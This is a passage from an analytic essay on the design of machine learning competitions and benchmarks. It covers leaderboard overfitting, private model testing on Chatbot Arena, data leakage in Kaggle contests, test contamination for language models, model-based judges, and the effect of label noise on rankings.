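Guyon and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They advise organisers to check the teams, limit submissions and keep everyone who beats the baseline instead of fixing k. Pavão's later chapter gives the same advice. Its baseline is the set of methods that organisers provide in a "starting kit", and he expects participants to accept this cutoff more readily than a fixed number of places.

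This is safer, but it gives up much of the benefit. It excludes people who just resubmit the starting kit. But if 900 of 1,000 equally good entrants beat the baseline, the best score among them is still about 3.2 standard deviations too high. The rule is most useful when most entrants are weak, which is also when the paradox is most harmful.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A participant can also exploit chance by entering many times and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the organisers of Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, let some companies test several versions of a model privately and choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

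Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. To measure the effect of chance, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The error bars were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. But a company can benefit from that difference if it can hide the lower score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

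It is harder to say how much a company gains from testing dozens of versions. The paper gives inconsistent figures for its own simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. If the error bars are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. A company would gain more by choosing among versions that really differ, but part of that gain would be a real improvement in how much users like the model.

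Private testing also gives a company users' prompts, which it can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks, so this looks like participant overfitting.

They asked the organisers to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. LMArena responded publicly that the study contained inaccuracies, and denied that it is unfair to a company when a competitor chooses to submit more models. This addresses fairness, but the statistical problem would remain even if every company tested 27 versions. Ranking each model only on votes cast after its release would remove the part of its lead that came from lucky early votes.

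### A contest that compared its two rankings

Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, report on a contest for AI agents in industrial maintenance, with one track for planning and one for execution. The organisers took each team's best public entry in each track and ran it on hidden scenarios with new kinds of equipment. The rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 for the 20 planning entries and −0.13 for the 13 execution entries.

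Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores do not predict hidden performance, but 13 entries are too few to establish this. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5. Each phase had only 11 scenarios, and under Guyon's rule it would have needed more than 300. It is also unclear how much of the change in scores was due to overfitting. The average planning score fell from 54 to 43, but the new equipment may have been harder to plan for. The average execution score barely changed.

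The contest also shows how hard it can be to check teams. More than half of the 149 registered teams listed several user accounts. Each member had to enrol separately, so this wasn't necessarily cheating, but the organisers had to match accounts to teams by hand.

The scoring rule is a bigger concern. In each track, the public score had a weight of 60% and the hidden score 30%. A measure of semantic similarity was supposed to supply the rest, but it was on the wrong scale and counted for almost nothing. The overall winner led the public execution ranking with 8 scenarios out of 11 but managed only 5 out of 11 in the hidden phase. Two teams that finished below it overall went from 5 to 7. The organisers gave twice as much weight to the scores that teams could tune, over as many as 50 attempts, although combining the phases can average out noise.

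## The book and the case for careful design: 2022 to 2026

The similarity score counted for almost nothing in the maintenance contest because of a design mistake that a larger test set would not have corrected. Guyon's talks and chapters since 2022 deal largely with design. In her 2022 NeurIPS keynote, *The Data-Centric Era*, she argued that machine learning is becoming an experimental science. She cited analyses concluding that progress through ever bigger data and deeper networks was not sustainable. Developers have since kept scaling and gained a lot from it, but her case for better experiments doesn't depend on scaling being unsustainable.

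In her 2023 tutorial, Guyon listed seven obstacles to repeating other researchers' experiments: private code, private data, biased data, the cost of experiments, restricted access to trained models, leaderboard overfitting and unreported negative results.

A well-run challenge removes several of these obstacles. Organisers can refuse to pay prizes until the winners publish their code, and the leaderboard shows the methods that failed alongside those that worked. Escalante and colleagues also recommend that teams describe their methods on forms called fact sheets. Teams should fill these in before the final ranking comes out, because the losers have little reason to do so afterwards. But a challenge also depends on private data, at least until the final phase is over.

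### The book

In *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, Pavão, Guyon and Viegas (2025) brought together advice from about 40 authors. They write in the foreword that the theory of challenge design has lagged behind the practice. The first of the book's three parts covers fundamentals. Guyon co-wrote its chapter on design with Escalante and colleagues, and its chapter on datasets with Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024). Pavão was the sole author of the chapter on judging. Part two reviews benchmarks and competitions in academia, industry and education, and part three covers practical matters such as platforms, incentives and costs.

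According to the website for the book *The Science Behind the Contests*, the chapters are under review at DMLR, a journal of data-centric machine learning research. At least two have appeared there, Pavão's and *Competition platforms* by Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024). The 2025 PDF of the whole book has 13 chapters, but the ones on industry competitions and on benchmarks are still marked "coming soon".

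### Designing a challenge

Escalante and colleagues think organisers most often go wrong by leaving the goal unclear, choosing a complicated metric or pursuing too many goals at once. They advise picking one main question and one simple metric to answer it, because a metric that combines several aims may reward progress on one at the expense of the others. If organisers have two main questions, they can run two tracks. The M5 forecasting competition used the same data for two tracks, one for single-number forecasts and one for estimates of their uncertainty.

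Even a good metric may not show why the winner won. Escalante and colleagues quote the AutoML researcher Frank Hutter's observation that, among skilled teams, the one with "the most manpower and engineering drive often wins". Guyon and her co-organisers had a similar suspicion about hyperparameters in 2003. Hutter proposes a separate contest for each component of a method. In one, for example, every team would use the same data and code and change only how the hyperparameters are tuned.

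A challenge should be neither trivial nor hopeless for its audience. Escalante and colleagues choose datasets by comparing the scores of several methods on each candidate, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the maximum. A dataset's intrinsic difficulty is the gap between the best score and 1, and its modelling difficulty is the gap between the best and worst scores. They select the datasets with the highest ratio of modelling difficulty to intrinsic difficulty.

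If the scores run from 0.3 to 0.9, the ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6. If they run from 0.1 to 0.4, the ratio is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and the task is probably too hard for now. But the ratio is misleading near the top of the scale. Scores from 0.989 to 0.999 give a ratio of 10, although all the methods are nearly perfect and only a very large test could separate them.

Some of these methods can serve as baselines in the starting kit, which also includes sample data and tutorials. The kit for the Cross-Domain Meta-Learning challenge had five baselines, the simplest of which guessed at random. Before the launch, volunteers who will not compete should look for flaws, and organizers can test the rules in a smaller trial contest.

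In her slides, Guyon recommends code submission, as in the AutoML challenges, to limit cheating. The design chapter describes several versions, which differ in how much participants see. Teams can submit a trained model for the organisers to run on the hidden test, or an untrained method that the platform both trains and tests. In the strictest version, teams see only a starting kit and sample data, and their program has to learn from a hidden collection of tasks by itself. Each step requires more computing from the organisers. Today's large models are too expensive to train on a contest platform, so organisers have to accept models that teams trained elsewhere, on data the organisers may never see.

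### Data leakage

A hidden test set does not protect against data leakage, which is information in the data that lets a model score well but would be absent in real use. Guyon's tutorial covers leakage and bias together and gives three examples.

Her example of sampling bias is a face classifier trained mostly on white men. If the test faces come from the same collection, the score won't show how badly the classifier does on everyone else. This inflates the score in much the same way as leakage, though it isn't strictly leakage because the data don't reveal any answers.

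Shortcut variables are features that happen to correlate with the answer. Guyon's example is pets photographed indoors and outdoors. If most of the cats are on sofas and most of the dogs on lawns, a model can tell them apart by the background and will then fail on a cat in a garden.

Information about the target can also leak into the features during data preparation. For example, doctors prescribe insulin after diagnosing diabetes, so a model that predicts diabetes from insulin prescriptions will do very well on old records but be useless for patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

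Leaks in real contests can be much harder to foresee. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes cases from more than a decade of Kaggle contests. In a 2021 contest, participants had to find artificial "alien" signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files one class at a time without resetting the timestamps, which revealed the classes. The program that made the artificial signals also used 16-bit numbers, while the background used 32-bit numbers, and this shifted the averages just enough to separate the two classes. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data. In medical images, the scanner model or a circle that a doctor had drawn around a worrying mole has revealed the answer.

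### Why a patient's images must stay together

Leakage can also come from the way organisers split the data, so Pavão advises keeping all of a patient's images on the same side of the split. Suppose a hospital supplies ten X-rays from each of 1,000 patients, and the organisers put a random 20% of the images in the test set. For any test image, the chance that none of the same patient's other nine images is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. A model that recognises patients, perhaps by the shape of their ribs, could get an almost perfect score without learning anything about the disease, and then do no better than chance on new patients.

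If the organisers instead assign 800 whole patients to training and 200 to the test, the test still has 2,000 images. But these are not all independent, so the error bar will be wider than the rule for test size suggests.

Splitting the data by patient is not always enough. Egele and colleagues mention a dataset in which all the patients with a given disease come from one hospital. A model can then infer the diagnosis from any trace of the hospital in the images, such as the type of scanner. The organisers would need sick and healthy patients from several hospitals, and they would have to reserve all the data from some hospitals for the test to find out whether the model works elsewhere.

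### Finding leaks before the participants do

The dataset chapter's main tool is metadata, which includes the date, device, operator, source and anything else that describes how an example came about. Egele and colleagues advise recording as much of it as possible. The team can then train a model on the suspect metadata alone, or add them to the ordinary features and see whether a feature selection method selects them. If the metadata predict the answer, the team should change how it collects the data.

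In a ChaLearn challenge on recognising personality, the organisers supplied more than 60 hours of recordings. One team got promising results without them, with a model that used only each person's age, gender and number of sessions. The organisers could have discovered this before the contest opened by running a test on the metadata.

Egele and colleagues say that metadata should not be correlated with the answer. This is too strict as a general rule, because age predicts many diseases and a doctor knows the patient's age. The organiser has to check whether a variable would be available, and equally informative, in real use.

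They also recommend looking at sample images from each class, removing duplicates, and running baselines during data collection. A laboratory can correct for instrument drift by measuring a known reference sample at regular intervals. But these checks could easily miss something like the 16-bit signals, since few people would think of recording numerical precision as metadata. Sculley and colleagues rightly argue that a crowd of contestants finds such leaks quickly, but contestants also have a reason to exploit them, so it is better if volunteers find them first.

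Test data should also be new to the participants. Escalante and colleagues suggest using public datasets in the development phase and new ones in the final phase. If organisers have to reuse public data in the test, they should disguise them or keep them hidden. Disguising data is the weaker protection, because participants can see through it. Sculley and colleagues include such cases in their list of leaks on Kaggle.

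### When a language model has already seen the test

A fresh test is much harder to guarantee for language models because developers train them on a large part of the internet, which may include the test. This problem, called contamination, resembles the one with patients, except that the organiser no longer controls the training set and often cannot inspect it. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test datasets.

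Sculley and colleagues propose a strict rule of thumb that a test has leaked as soon as someone shares it online or sends it to a model over the internet. By that rule, no published, unchanging benchmark can be trustworthy for long. Organisers have to choose between reproducible results and uncontaminated ones, and the group would give up reproducibility. They want the field to rely on contests that test many models on a new task at the same time.

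Their best examples are contests whose test did not exist when the teams built their models. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored them months later against newly published findings. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, mathematicians wrote new problems. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize froze the submitted models for three months, then tested them on software problems that people had reported during that time. The opening chapter of Pavão and colleagues' book describes an older contest based on the same idea. In CASP, held since 1994, teams predict protein structures that only the organisers know, and the AI system AlphaFold proved its accuracy there.

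Everyone who wrote the position paper did the work at Kaggle, a Google subsidiary whose main activity is hosting such contests. Two of them, Addison Howard and Walter Reade, also co-wrote the design chapter with Guyon. Guyon works at Google DeepMind and sits on Kaggle's research advisory board, whose members are thanked in the paper for discussions. Agreement between the paper and the book is therefore not independent confirmation.

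The paper makes a good case for fresh data, but a weaker one for contests in general. Its list of leaks shows that contests are not safe by default, and a benchmark could also use questions whose answers do not exist yet. Kaggle can guarantee that test data stay hidden only when it runs the submitted models without network access. Companies that keep their models closed are unlikely to hand them over, so a contest run this way may leave out the strongest models. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens compared eight platforms, and Kaggle was one of two that did not support staged contests.

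*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language model benchmarks, gives contamination less weight. Preparing for contamination is one of its eight recommendations, along with defining what the test should measure and using statistics to compare models.

### Predicting which questions an AI will get right

Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, open from September 1 to November 30, 2026, followed much of the book's advice. Participants wrote programs that took a description of an AI system and a question, and returned the probability p that the system answered correctly. The platform compared these predictions with recorded results that the organisers had never released. The metric was the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a program that always returns 0.5 scores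 0.25.

The contest had one question, a simple metric and a starter kit. It ran on Codabench, an open-source platform that Guyon helped create. The ten best teams must publish their code, and every team that submitted an entry can co-author the paper on the results.

But the contest had a single phase with continuous feedback, whereas the book recommends a final phase without feedback. The platform scored each submission on a new draw of up to 1,000 results. This made it harder to tune a program to particular answers, but it gave teams that submitted often more chances of a lucky draw. The organisers planned a last round of scoring at the deadline, which would remove that luck if it used the same new data for everyone.

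Programs could also consult commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which meant sending the questions to those companies. By the Kaggle rule, those questions have leaked. The damage is limited because participants had to predict whether each system had answered correctly, and the question alone doesn't reveal that.

### AI models as judges

A program can check the answers in most of these contests, but it can't check summaries and essays in the same way. Pavão suggests having either people or another model evaluate them. Human evaluation is slow and expensive. *Auto-survey Challenge* (Khuong and Rachmat, 2023) describes a contest in which entrants submitted AI models that wrote survey articles from prompts and then reviewed articles, while the human organisers acted as journal editors. The criteria included clarity, suitable references and the substance of the content.

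A model used as a judge may have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the article. It may miss an invented reference that it could have produced itself, and it may give higher scores to prose that resembles its own. Developers can also tune a model to score well with a particular judge, which is another form of participant overfitting. Organisers can check for favouritism by asking people to score a sample of articles without knowing who wrote them, then testing whether the model scores its own work higher than they do.

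### Moritz Hardt on what is broken

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, co-wrote two of the studies described earlier, on overfitting in Kaggle contests and on the diversity of benchmarks. In 2021 he moderated a NeurIPS panel on benchmarks that included Guyon. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but repairable.

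Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reviews critics' complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and overfitting, and often fail to predict how models do in the real world. Yet the field made rapid progress with them. He explains this by arguing that a benchmark's main scientific product is the ranking of the models, and that their scores matter less. For example, when researchers retested image classifiers on newly collected pictures, the models stayed in nearly the same order. Guyon also treats a stable ranking as the real goal.

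Egele and colleagues recommend having several people label each example, to measure how much they agree and to expose bias. But according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of research by Hardt's group, one label per example is best for benchmarking when annotators are unreliable.

For example, suppose an organiser can pay for 3,000 labels on a two-class task, and annotators are independently wrong 20% of the time. The organiser can buy one label for each of 3,000 examples or three labels for each of 1,000. With three labels per example, the majority label is wrong 10.4% of the time.

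Two models' scores differ only because of the examples on which the models disagree, and on those a wrong label counts in favor of the wrong model. If a share q of the labels is wrong, the measured gap between the models shrinks on average to 1 − 2q of its true size, which is 60% with single labels and 79% with majority labels. But majority labels leave a third as many examples, which makes the random error in the gap √3, or about 1.73, times as large. The ratio of the gap to its error is therefore proportional to 0.60 with single labels and 0.79/1.73, or 0.46, with majority labels, so single labels give the clearer ranking.

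The scores are less accurate, though. A model that is right 90% of the time would appear right only 74% of the time. Egele and colleagues' advice is therefore better for organisers who need accurate scores, or who have plenty of annotators but few patients.

Hardt's group has also proved that progress can stall after a few rounds on "dynamic" benchmarks, whose makers repeatedly collect examples designed to defeat the current models. The proof does not necessarily apply to Kaggle's plan of constantly supplying new tasks, because new tasks need not be chosen that way.

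Rankings are robust only to flaws that affect all models about equally. Noisy labels often do, but a leak helps whoever finds it, and contamination helps developers whose training data included the test. Researchers using the older image benchmarks generally trained on the same published examples, so differences in training data mattered less. Language model developers each choose their own training data, so contamination can change the models' order as well as their scores.
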